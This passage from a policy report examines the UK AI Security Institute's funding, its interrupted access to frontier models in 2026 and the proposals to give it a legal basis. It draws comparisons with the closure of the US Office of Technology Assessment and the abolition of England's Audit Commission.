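| Money, 2026 | about $80 million to $90 million | about $15 million, including a $5 million loan |
| Staff, 2026 | more than 100 technical staff | less than a third of the UK total |

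The implied British figure for 2026 is roughly £60 million to £70 million. The earlier figure of £100 million matches the taskforce's initial grant, which may have been meant to cover more than one year, so the apparent fall may not be a real one. The number of researchers rose over the same period, so there is no sign of a cut that damaged the institute's work.

The two budgets are an imprecise measure of testing capacity because the UK institute also gives grants to outside researchers, and its American counterpart can draw on NIST's laboratories and administration.

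The gap between the UK and US institutes' budgets will widen. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the UK institute's testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years the money would cover. Spread over four years, it would add £30 million a year, more than twice the US institute's 2026 budget.

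Hiring remains difficult despite the institute's funding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing excellent technical staff into government despite paying less than private companies, and call them its most critical asset. Recruits accept lower pay partly because of the work, which includes examining models that few other people can see. If the institute lost access to those models for long, it would probably also find it harder to keep its staff.

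### The September 2026 request

In May 2026 a minister told MPs that the institute was one of the only labs in the world that had engaged with all the frontier companies, according to Westminster Brief. Four months later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had reportedly helped stop the US institute from publishing its reviews in June. Administration officials said they wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners, and one said this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

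Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had made available only to some US organisations, and said it was working with the US government to widen access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as one of two occasions within a month on which Anthropic did not submit a model. The other involved Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched on 22 September, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI declined to comment, so what it withheld is less clear.

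On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give the institute early access to their models without defying the president, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British government said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government.

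Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was probably longer for Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic had held that model back before Politico's story. Access resumed too late for the institute to test Opus 5.5 before release, as the public had already been using the model for almost three weeks.

The loss was easy to reverse in most respects. The institute still had its staff, tools and old results, so testing could resume as soon as the developers sent the models. A government that had closed its institute would have had nobody to run the tests, even with the same permission from Washington. But the episode also showed that a well-funded institute can lose part of its capacity because of a foreign government's decision, and British ministers could do little except negotiate.

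Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should rely less on early access. They suggest that it help British firms become trusted testers of AI systems, develop its Inspect software into an industry standard, and study how to verify developers' claims. This would give it useful work that no foreign official could interrupt, but it would also be a form of repurposing. Assigning some of its 100 technical staff to help companies win contracts would leave fewer to look for dangerous abilities in new models, which few other public bodies can do.

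### Proposals for a legal basis

No British law requires the institute to exist or lets it demand a model. The Labour government elected in 2024 had planned to establish the institute in law. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, Kyle told large technology companies that a coming AI bill would turn it into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Parliament had passed no such law by December 2026.

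In May 2025 a public petition called for the institute to receive legal authority to evaluate models before companies deployed them in the UK. The idea evidently had little public support at the time. An early count on Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025) showed 15 signatures, and a petition needs 10,000 before the government has to respond.

The proposed arm's-length status would make the institute harder to close and its findings harder for ministers to suppress, but developers could still refuse to provide models. The proposed power to demand models would only partly solve this. An American company under pressure from the White House might delay its British release instead of complying. It would also be easier for the law to make a company hand over a model than to secure the engineers' help that a good test needs, and a company that resents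 the request could supply only the minimum.

Even so, a legal power would have strengthened Britain's position in September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI faced a request from the US government and had made Britain only a voluntary promise. A legal duty to Britain would at least have given them a reason to ask the US government for an exception.

On 12 October 2026, the government said it would examine changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Officials would learn from these reports about incidents and near misses after they occurred, but the reports would not give the institute models to test before release.

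### The international network

Institutes in several countries share methods, which could reduce the loss if one of them closes. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, Britain often helped other countries set up their institutes. In November 2024 governments, including those of the US and the UK, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

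Software is the most durable thing the institutes share. Several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, use the testing software Inspect. A new team that had learned to use Inspect could read and rerun another country's tests without rebuilding them, if it was allowed to have them.

Members have also tested models together. Their first joint exercise, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, so it required no secret access. Joint testing is a good way to learn whether two institutes get the same result from the same test, and an institute that lost its records could recover some of them from its partners. But private question sets, classified knowledge about weapons and the results of tests on unreleased models are much harder to share, because each government and developer has reasons to restrict them.

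The network therefore preserves published methods well but little else. Two institutes that work together as closely as the American and British ones did on Kimi K3 know much more about each other's tests than ordinary members do. If either closed, the other's staff would still have some of its know-how, but a government could not count on borrowing them.

### Standing under the Burnham government

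Ministers have moved the institute closer to the centre of government. The government's page for the AI Security Institute now describes it as part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, though the institute's own website still places it in the science department. The move required no public vote. The institute's leadership has also changed. Ilott was director in late 2024 and Beaumont a year later, and by November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were in charge. De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI in 2023, so he returned with some knowledge of how the government built the institute.

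De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks from AI. Burnham asked them to publish the letter, and it appeared on 30 November as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

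Burnham used the letter the same day, telling a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it might improve itself without human direction. He called for an international agreement that people must always keep control. According to *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and to work with the institute, but announced no power to make them do so.

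In the same year that American officials stopped the US institute from publishing its reviews, a British prime minister asked the UK institute to publish its advice. Yet Burnham's attention to the UK institute is his own choice, as Biden's attention to the US institute was. The letter also supported a policy that Burnham wanted to promote, so it does not show how his government would treat an unwelcome finding, such as evidence of danger in a model that public services depend on. A later prime minister who found the institute's warnings inconvenient could leave its letters unpublished, or move it to a less important department, without asking Parliament.

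## The Office of Technology Assessment after 1995

Neither AI safety institute is protected by a statute of its own, and supporters of both have asked for one. The US Congress created an expert body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), by statute in 1972 but stopped funding it in 1995. The office is still closed 31 years later, although Congress never repealed the statute.

### What the office did

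In the 1960s, the executive branch sent Congress many proposals for new technology. The experts who testified about them often worked for the agencies seeking the funding, and members wanted their own advisers. During the 1972 debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that they were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history last updated in 2020. OTA's job was to give Congress early notice of the good and bad effects a technology might have.

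A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the office. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director sooner. It could also issue subpoenas.

A study typically began when the chair of a congressional committee asked for one. The board could also start a study, and so could the director after consulting the board. Staff defined the question with an advisory panel and outside contractors, gathered evidence, wrote a draft and sent it to other experts for review. The finished report went to the committee and normally to the public. In it, staff set out options and their likely consequences but did not tell Congress which to choose. A study usually took 18 months to two years, according to press reports at the time. Staff also gave briefings, testimony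 and informal advice.

OTA's second director, Russell Peterson, tried to set a broad agenda of his own. The board resented this, and he lasted barely a year, according to the encyclopedia article *Office of Technology Assessment*. His successor, John Gibbons, went back to answering committees' requests. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA became neutral because it served many committees whose leaders disagreed with one another, which made taking sides risky.

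OTA's budget reached $21.3 million in fiscal year 1995. Congress capped its staff at 143 employees, but the government reported a workforce of 197 for 1994. The count by then probably included contractors. Over its life, the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

### The case against it

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 on a promise of smaller government, and Congress's own budget was an obvious first place to cut. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay written before OTA closed, records that the Senate Republican Policy Committee wanted to eliminate the agency. The committee thought the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers members' research questions, could probably take over many of OTA's duties.

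Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own spending, told the House in June 1995 that CRS and GAO were already doing much the same work as OTA. He conceded that OTA had "done a good job".

Some of these complaints were old and came from both parties. In 1979 Jim Sasser, a Democrat who chaired the equivalent Senate subcommittee, passed on colleagues' concerns that OTA duplicated other agencies' studies, that its contracts ran over budget or late, and that most of its reports sat unused in a warehouse. OTA replied that the overruns came mainly from changes in the scope of the work.

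Slowness was probably the most common complaint about OTA, among its supporters as well as its critics. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that OTA's reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. But the National Academies, a private non-profit body of scientists that advises the government and one of the proposed replacements, was no faster. It took 18 months on average to complete a study, and often needed another six to nine months beforehand to agree a contract.

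The charge of partisanship centred on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In a background paper for OTA, the physicist Ashton Carter was sceptical of the idea. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls in general but accused one of its divisions of putting the political goal of discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis. Experts at the missile defence office and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the paper's accuracy. Gibbons then asked three analysts to review it, and they commended it. Heritage described all three as unsympathetic to missile defence.

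Nobody has shown that OTA routinely slanted its reports. But committee chairs come from the majority party, and Democrats controlled the House for all but the last nine months of OTA's existence. Republicans could therefore see OTA as an office that mostly studied what Democrats requested, even if each report was fair. Having equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans on its board did not remove that suspicion.

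Two House Republicans, Amo Houghton and Henry Hyde, tried to save OTA's work by moving it to the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Houghton proposed transferring most of OTA's analysts and money, and Hyde told the House that this would cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduce the budget from $22 million to $15 million. Accounts of the vote conflict. A Senate committee wrote that the House had adopted a transfer, while CRS states that Houghton's amendment did not pass. The Senate committee opposed a merger because it thought CRS would suffer, and Congress closed OTA without one.

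The office shut on 29 September 1995, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*. Congress gave it $3.6 million for an "orderly closure". The spending law also referred to the office's "abolition", but left the 1972 act in place.

### The staff, the advisers and the reports

OTA's staff lost their jobs as a group, and Congress provided severance pay. Their later careers are poorly documented. Peter Blair, a former OTA assistant director, went on to run the engineering and physical sciences division at the National Academies. In 2006 he told a House committee that the Academies' methods were less suited to weighing the wider policy effects of different choices, and he suggested that the Academies set up a unit that worked more like OTA. A decade after the closure, Blair still knew how to produce an OTA study but no longer had an organisation built to do it.

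The advisers were easier to keep in principle, because they had jobs elsewhere. OTA's advisory council had ten members from outside government plus the heads of GAO and CRS, and the staff recruited more experts for each study. These people were still experts in fields such as energy and medicine after the office closed, but Congress had lost the staff who knew which of them to call and the budget to contract with them. The council still exists in law but has no members.

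GAO found a partial substitute. For its first technology assessment, in 2002, it used an existing contract with the National Academies to arrange two meetings at which 35 outside experts gave advice. This let GAO bring experts together quickly, but it depended on another organisation.

The published reports survived almost intact. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has kept an online archive for decades, as it notes in *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*. Princeton University and the University of North Texas also host copies. In 2006 Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, said many of the reports were still useful. But they do not cover technologies invented after they were written. The archive contains mainly what OTA published, so it preserves little of what staff knew about handling a hostile committee chair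 or choosing a balanced panel.

Congress closed the office instead of keeping it dormant with a small core staff. Anyone who wanted to restart it would have the old reports and the law that created it, but would have to rebuild everything else.

### GAO's trials and the failed votes

The Congressional Research Service found no bills introduced from 1997 to 2000 to revive the office. Members at first turned to the National Academies instead, requesting or requiring 59 reports in 1997 and 1998, compared with the usual 22 or so per two-year Congress. By 2001 and 2002 the number had fallen back to normal. Members may have wanted less advice, or may have found the Academies' reports too slow or too expensive.

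In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial technology assessment. Three senators asked for a study of border control technologies. In November 2002, seven years after OTA closed, GAO published its first technology assessment, a report on biometrics such as fingerprint and face recognition. Congress reviewed the trial favourably but kept the programme small. In 2004 the House rejected an amendment to give GAO $30 million for a technology assessment centre. For the 2008 financial year, Congress provided $2.5 million.

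GAO published only 16 technology assessments from 2002 to April 2020, with none between April 2005 and July 2010 or between September 2011 and July 2015. Packard's claim that other agencies could do the same work was therefore wrong as a forecast of what they would do, at least without more money and people.

Supporters of OTA meanwhile tried to restart the office itself:

| Year | Proposal | Result |
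|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $20 million a year, with 87 co-sponsors | no vote |
| 2003 | $20 million a year, with 65 co-sponsors | no vote |
| 2007 | $25 million a year | no vote |
| 2011 and 2014 | $2.5 million | House rejected both |
| 2016 | $2.5 million | House rejected it, 179 to 223 |
| 2017 and 2018 | restart funding, $2.5 million in 2017 | House rejected both |
| 2019 | $6 million | House approved it, but the final law left it out |

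The sums requested after 2007 were small enough that cost alone probably does not explain the defeats. A 2004 article in *The New Atlantis* attributed Republican opposition mainly to the belief that OTA had been biased. That belief had persisted even though OTA's staff had stopped working for Congress in that role nine years earlier.

In 2018 Congress commissioned a study from the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a non-profit that advises on how government is run. NAPA reported in October 2019 that Congress needed more expertise in science and technology. It recommended expanding the work of GAO and CRS and creating a small office under a congressional science adviser, who would help committees recruit specialists and use the advice they received.

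Although OTA's statute was still in force, NAPA did not assess whether to reopen the office. It reasoned that Congress had spent almost two decades building up technology assessment at GAO and had evidently made its choice. Michael McCord, a member of NAPA's panel, told a House committee that reopening OTA would not be a terrible idea, but he doubted that enough members would support such an office for long.

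### GAO's science and technology team

GAO created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in January 2019, with encouragement from Congress. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) gives the team's size as 49 people in 2019 and a projected 175 in 2025, and GAO (2022) recorded 116 staff in 2021. The projected figure would make the team larger than OTA, which was permitted 143 employees, but the team also audits federal science programmes, which OTA did not do.

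By February 2025 the team had published 32 technology assessments, about five a year, compared with roughly one a year under the earlier programme. It had also published 53 two-page explainers, which take about three months each to produce, and in 2024 it gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations. Its assessments cover subjects such as fusion energy, quantum computing and generative AI. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, Williams Brown (2026) gave the Senate a list of 44 assessments, including some still in progress.

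The two bodies compare as follows:

| | OTA in its last years | GAO's science team |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | up to 143 employees, plus contractors | 49 in 2019, a projected 175 in 2025 |
| Main products | long assessments and background papers | assessments, two-page explainers and audits |
| Who could start an assessment | committee chairs, the board, or the director after consulting the board | Congress, or GAO itself |
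| Oversight | its own board of 12 members of Congress | GAO's head, the comptroller general |
| Legal basis for assessments | the 1972 act | instructions accompanying spending bills, as of 2020 |

GAO's team now does most of what OTA did. It writes detailed studies, consults outside experts and presents policy options. In 2018 the American Action Forum, a think tank, criticised GAO's reports for offering few options, but a 2023 assessment of regenerative medicine contained 11. The team also handles small tasks faster than OTA did, and can sometimes answer a member's question within 24 hours.

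It took longer to restore the search for technologies that Congress had not yet thought to ask about. NAPA found in 2019 that no agency claimed responsibility for reporting regularly on such technologies, although GAO had done some similar work. GAO published the first report in its own series in November 2024, 29 years after OTA closed.

By its own assessment, GAO has substantially closed the gaps NAPA identified. The Lincoln Network and Demand Progress, two policy groups, doubted in 2019 that an organisation of auditors could adapt to questions about values and the distant future. GAO still has no equivalent of OTA's board, which gave 12 members of Congress from both parties a personal stake in the work. But the board also limited what OTA's director could investigate, whereas GAO often starts assessments on its own initiative.

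Congress and GAO took more than twenty years to decide in earnest to rebuild, and the team then passed OTA's permitted staff numbers in about six. This suggests that the practical work of rebuilding was not the main cause of delay. GAO could hire under its existing management and reputation, which a new office would not have had.

The figures may overstate the recovery for another reason. OTA based its studies mainly on information that other experts could also obtain, and its statute prohibited it from running laboratories or test facilities. Rebuilding an AI safety institute would require access to models and technical tools that GAO's team did not need for its assessments.

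The new team is also exposed to disputes unrelated to science. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws, and GAO's own funding has become contentious. In June 2025 Gene Dodaro, then comptroller general, warned that a proposed House cut would eliminate at least 2,200 jobs, or 63% of GAO's workforce, MeriTalk reported. He said it would also reverse the effort to build scientific expertise. The attempt to cut the budget nearly in half failed, according to Roll Call's *Legislative branch hearing sidesteps last year’s drama* (2026).

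House appropriators tried again in May 2026, proposing to cut GAO's budget by 25%. Heller (2026) reports in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* that Senate Republicans instead proposed in November to raise it by nearly 6%, to $860 million. Even with that increase, GAO would have 10.2% fewer staff than at the end of the 2024 financial year, because costs have risen faster than its budget. Williams Brown did not say how many of the lost posts would come from the science team. Congress had not settled the budget by early December.

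### Whether Congress was worse informed

Advocates of revival often treat the closure as the reason Congress struggles with technology. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* cites hearings in which members showed they knew too little to deal with subjects such as social media and cryptocurrency. These hearings do not show what members would have known if OTA had survived, since some might not have read its studies.

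The sharp drop in technology assessments for Congress after 1995 is well documented. Congress no longer had its own assessment office, and no agency published a replacement assessment until GAO's first report in 2002. Congress then received about one a year until GAO expanded, so the supply stayed low for more than two decades.

It is plausible that the loss of OTA led to worse laws, but this is much harder to show. A researcher would need to compare similar bills that Congress debated with and without OTA's help, and account for other changes. One of the most important was the loss of other staff. R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018) cites figures showing that, since 1985, Congress had cut CRS by 29%, GAO by 41% and House committee staff by half. Those cuts could explain more of any decline in the quality of lawmaking than the loss of OTA, which had 143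 employees.

The same figures also weaken the original argument for closure. Packard expected CRS and GAO to absorb OTA's essential work, but both had fewer people to do it. Senator Daniel Inouye had warned in 1995 that the other agencies were likely to face smaller budgets or more responsibilities. CRS reorganised in 1999 and spread most of its science analysts among other subjects. Blair thought this weakened its coverage of science policy, while CRS managers thought it improved their advice.

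Sceptics doubt that Congress lacked information. A 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center called Congress "one of the most advised bodies in the world" and concluded that the main problem was a mismatch between the information it received and what it could absorb. NAPA reached a similar view. Between 1981 and 2015, committee staff fell by 38%, so fewer people had time to read a technical report and turn it into an amendment. If the sceptics are right, reopening OTA alone would have helped less than its supporters hoped.

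Yet the Belfer Center also recommended a new congressional body for science and technology. Much of the advice Congress receives comes from lobbyists, companies and executive agencies with interests of their own, and members founded OTA partly to check such advice. The number of reports reaching Congress is a poor measure of whether members can trust them. In reply to a critic, Persons, a former chief scientist at GAO, gave examples of GAO's technical consulting and training for congressional staff. His reply is fair for the years after 2019, but it does not apply to the long period before GAO expanded.

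At most, the evidence shows that Congress lost a trusted source of detailed analysis and was slow to replace it. No one knows how many bad decisions followed.

### Why the law did not bring the office back

The 1972 act gives OTA duties and powers but no money. Congress has to fund the office every year, so a majority could close it by withholding the next year's budget. After 1995, the burden of winning a vote shifted from critics who wanted to close OTA to supporters who wanted to bring it back.

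If the vote had succeeded, the leaders of the House and Senate would still have had to appoint a new board, which would have chosen a director, who would then have hired analysts and found offices. Senators last served on the board in 1995. Any leader who disliked the idea could have delayed these steps. With a first-year budget of $2.5 million, the director could have hired only a small fraction of the old staff.

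The replacements for OTA also made it harder to justify reviving the office. GAO's assessments were useful, but each time its programme grew, members who opposed a separate office could argue more convincingly that Congress already had what it needed.

The statute still had value because it spared supporters the work of drafting a new law and reaching agreement on OTA's powers, which include the right to demand information from executive agencies. Congress can revive a defunded agency when enough members want it back. It also defunded the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small body that advises on government procedure, in 1995, then revived it in 2009 with an appropriation of $1.5 million. But that revival took 14 years, and the conference needed far less money than OTA.

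Keeping the old law also keeps the design that critics objected to. In 2019 Representative Mark Takano and Senator Thom Tillis introduced bills to rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and change how it worked. Under the bills, any member could have requested a study, staff could have given quick advice without the board's approval, and party leaders in each chamber would have chosen the board jointly. These changes addressed complaints that OTA was slow and biased, but amending the statute meant reopening the debate that keeping it was supposed to avoid.

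In October 2026, Takano and four other representatives, including the Republican Jay Obernolte, launched another attempt to revive the office (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). Supporters said it would help lawmakers deal with AI and other new technology (Will, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that a new office will last only if members keep bringing it questions. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, and the office would still need an appropriation before it could hire anyone.

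## The abolition of England's Audit Commission

Until 2015 the Audit Commission oversaw the auditing of councils and other local public bodies in England. Unlike OTA's advice to Congress, these audits were required by law, so when the commission closed, the government had to divide the work among other organisations. Audits stayed on time for two years and then fell far behind. In December 2026 the government launched the Local Audit Office to bring several of the commission's old duties back together.

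### What the commission did

Auditors check whether a council's accounts give a true picture of its finances. In the English public sector they also judge whether the council has proper arrangements for getting value for money. The commission began work in April 1983. It set the auditors' standards, monitored their work and chose the auditor for each body, so a council could not pick one that was likely to be lenient.

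Private firms carried out some of the audits under contract, and the commission's own staff, the fifth largest audit practice in the country, did the rest. The commission employed 2,000 people in 2010, according to the BBC's *Eric Pickles announces plans to scrap Audit Commission*. Most of its money came from fees that local bodies paid for their audits.

Because the commission covered the whole country, it could compare one council with another. It inspected councils, published national research and ran the National Fraud Initiative, which matched records from different public bodies to find suspicious payments, such as a pension still going to someone another body had recorded as dead. Local Government Lawyer reported in 2010 that the initiative had detected more than £200 million of fraud.

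### The case against it

Eric Pickles, the communities secretary in the new coalition government, announced on 13 August 2010 that he would disband the commission. He had told its chairman, Michael O'Higgins, earlier that day, according to Hansard's *Audit Commission Debate* (2010). The staff learned of the decision by email.

In the announcement, *Eric Pickles to disband Audit Commission in new era of town hall*, ministers argued that the commission had come to serve central government instead of local people. It judged services largely against targets that ministers had set, and Pickles called it "the creature of the Whitehall state". He wanted councils to choose their own auditors in a competitive market, and he expected residents to become "armchair auditors" who would hold councils to account for their spending. The government estimated that abolition would save £50 million a year.

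Ministers also accused the commission of extravagance, including trips to the races. Kaffash (2010) reported that O'Higgins denied the accusations, and that nobody had yet scrutinised the financial case for abolition. O'Higgins was already considering moving some of the commission's work into the private sector. He and Pickles therefore disagreed less about using private auditors than about whether England needed a separate national body to oversee them.

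By 2014 ministers expected the abolition to save £1.35 billion over ten years, most of it for councils, according to the ministerial statement *Local audit*. That is £135 million a year, nearly three times the first estimate.

### Where its work went

Parliament had created the commission by statute, so only Parliament could abolish it. Pickles hoped to have a new system in place for the 2012-13 financial year. But the Local Audit and Accountability Act did not become law until January 2014, and the commission closed on 31 March 2015, more than four and a half years after his announcement.

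The Audit Commission's statute delayed its closure but did not preserve its capacity. Ministers ended its inspections in 2010. In 2012 the commission outsourced its remaining in-house audits, and the auditors moved to the private firms that won the contracts. By the time Parliament passed the act abolishing the commission in 2014, the state no longer employed the people needed to run it as before. An AI safety institute established by statute could lose its testers in the same way.

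The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits central government for Parliament, was one of the organisations that took over local audit, according to its *Progress update* (2023).

| Work of the commission | Who did it after abolition |
|---|---|
| Choosing auditors and setting fees | Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a company, for bodies that joined its national scheme |
| Carrying out audits | private firms |
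| Writing the code that auditors follow | the NAO |
| Checking the quality of audits | the Financial Reporting Council for the largest bodies, an accountants' institute for the rest |
| Matching data to find fraud | the Cabinet Office |
| Inspecting councils' overall performance | nobody |
| Making the whole system work | nobody with a legal duty to do so |

Ministers ended the inspections on purpose, and councils that found them a burden may not have missed them. Ministers seem to have given less thought to the last row of the table. The local government ministry was answerable to Parliament for the system, but no organisation had a statutory duty to spot and act on problems such as too few firms wanting the work. The government also no longer had its own auditors to send if a firm dropped out.

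The armchair auditors did not fill the gap. Pickles has since admitted that the idea did not work, according to The MJ's *No going back on audit*. In November 2026, MHCLG's *Overhauling the local audit system* proposed abolishing the 2015 transparency code, which tells councils what data to publish.

### Late audits and the backlog

The NAO's figures show how many local government bodies published audited accounts by the legal deadline. The last column shows how long auditors had between the deadlines for draft and audited accounts.

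| Financial year | Published on time | Time for the final audit work |
|---|---|---|
| 2015-16 | 97% | 3 months |
| 2016-17 | 95% | 3 months |
| 2017-18 | 87% | 2 months |
| 2018-19 | 57% | 2 months |
| 2019-20 | 45% | 3 months |
| 2020-21 | 9% | 2 months |
| 2021-22 | 12% | 4 months |

The share of bodies that met the original deadline fell to 1% for 2022-23, according to the government's *Addressing the local audit backlog in England*. That is about five of the close to 500 bodies in the system.

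Unfinished audits accumulated from one year to the next. PSAA counted 632 overdue audit opinions at the end of November 2022. The backlog peaked at 918 in September 2023, nearly two for each body.

Delays also spread to central government. For example, some Ministry of Justice agencies have staff in local government pension schemes. The NAO could not sign off the ministry's 2021-22 accounts until local auditors had checked those schemes, which helped to delay the accounts by several months. In 2022 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the House of Commons, called local audit opinions "shockingly late". It pointed out that the government relied on local people to hold councils to account, and they could not do that properly without audited figures.

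Few firms wanted to audit councils. Before 2022 PSAA had contracts with five firms, two of which held 70% of the market by value. When it invited new bids that year, three firms joined and two left, bringing the total to six. PSAA also told councils to expect fees to rise by about 150%. Ministers had counted lower fees among the benefits of abolition, so the increase offset some of councils' savings, though part of it paid for extra work now required of auditors.

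Experienced auditors were even scarcer. Only a "key audit partner" can take responsibility for the main judgements in a local audit. The Public Accounts Committee heard that most of these partners were over 50, and it warned of a "missing generation" behind them. The official register listed 98 partners in spring 2021 and 99 by January 2023. Twenty had joined in that time, so about 19 must have left.

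### Accounts without full assurance

In July 2024 a new Labour government decided to clear the backlog by setting "backstop" dates. A local body must publish its accounts by the backstop date even if its auditor has not finished. The auditor can then issue a disclaimed opinion, which means the auditor could not get enough evidence to say whether the accounts are right.

This removed hundreds of audits from the backlog without anyone completing them. It was probably necessary, because auditors still working on accounts from 2020 could not start on recent ones. But readers of the unaudited accounts will never get the assurance that an audit would have given them at the time.

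A disclaimed opinion also makes later audits harder. If an auditor never verified what a council owned and owed in March 2023, the next year's accounts start from unverified figures, and the next auditor must either check them or warn that they may be wrong. The government is giving councils grants towards the cost of rebuilding assurance, and it has set backstop dates for every year up to 2027-28.

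The NAO has also been unable to vouch for the Whole of Government Accounts, which combine the accounts of more than 10,000 public organisations. In June 2026 it disclaimed them for the third year running, citing the crisis in local government accounting (Eichler, *Government accounts disclaimed again over local audit gaps*, 2026). Only 5% of English local authorities had submitted audited accounts for 2024-25 on time (Civil Service World, *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts for third year*, 2026). Also in June 2026, PSAA's chair, Bill Butler, gave MPs a stark warning about the state of local audit despite the progress on the backlog (Lepper, *Survey reveals audit still struggling*, 2026).

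### How much abolition was to blame

The pandemic is the most obvious alternative explanation. It disrupted councils' finance teams as well as their auditors, and the NAO found that it had a significant effect on the 2019-20 accounts. But the share of accounts published on time had already fallen by 40 percentage points, to 57%, by the July 2019 deadline for the 2018-19 accounts, before the pandemic began. The ministry itself said the problems in local audit were older than the pandemic.

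Starting with the 2017-18 accounts, the government had also moved the deadline two months earlier, which cut the time for final audit work from three months to two. This may explain the first fall, from 95% to 87%, but it cannot explain the next one, because the deadline did not change again that year. Even with four months for the 2021-22 accounts, auditors finished only 12% on time, though by then many of them were still working on earlier years.

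Audits had also become harder to do. After several large companies collapsed, the Financial Reporting Council demanded more thorough work from auditors, who began to spend more time checking the value of council property and pensions. The committee heard that some of this work was out of proportion to the risks. In January 2022 the regulator fined an audit firm £250,000, its first penalty for a local audit. The MJ argued that the fine changed how auditors behaved. The fine may have slowed the recovery, but it came months after the fall to 9%.

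Councils contributed to the delays too. *Local authority financial reporting and external audit in England* (Murphy, Eckersley and colleagues, 2021) describes growing concern about councils' finances after a decade of funding cuts. Many councils had taken up commercial ventures, which complicated their accounts, and they were short of qualified staff to prepare them. The NAO had no published data on how many draft accounts were late or poor, so it is hard to divide the blame between councils and auditors.

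These causes would have put pressure on the commission too if it had survived, but the timing suggests that abolition played a part. The on-time audits of 2015-16 and 2016-17 took place under contracts that predated the new system. Local bodies began to appoint firms under the new arrangements for 2018-19, when the share of audits finished on time fell by 30 percentage points. PSAA gave price half the marks when it chose those firms, then cut this to 20% in 2022 because councils and firms were worried about performance. A low price leaves a firm less money for experienced staff, but regulators were also raising their demands in the same years, and the figures cannot separate the two effects.

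There is stronger evidence that abolition slowed the response. Sir Tony Redmond's review, commissioned by ministers, found in September 2020 that no organisation had a legal duty to lead or coordinate local audit. It proposed a single Office of Local Audit and Regulation to manage audit contracts, write the code of audit practice and regulate auditors.

The government first responded that December, in MHCLG's *Local authority financial reporting and external audit* (2020). In May 2021 it rejected the idea of putting all these duties in one body. It planned instead for a new regulator of company audits to lead local audit. It first expected the regulator to open in 2023 at the earliest, and later expected it to open in 2024. The Public Accounts Committee said in July 2021 that local audit could not wait for the new regulator, and seven months later it found that the ministry had not acted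 with enough urgency. The regulator had not opened by November 2025.

A surviving commission might have made its own mistakes, but it would have seen the delays across the country as they began, and it could have changed fees or contracts without waiting for ministers to decide who was in charge. If it had also kept its in-house audit practice, it could have sent its own auditors to the councils furthest behind.

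### The Local Audit Office

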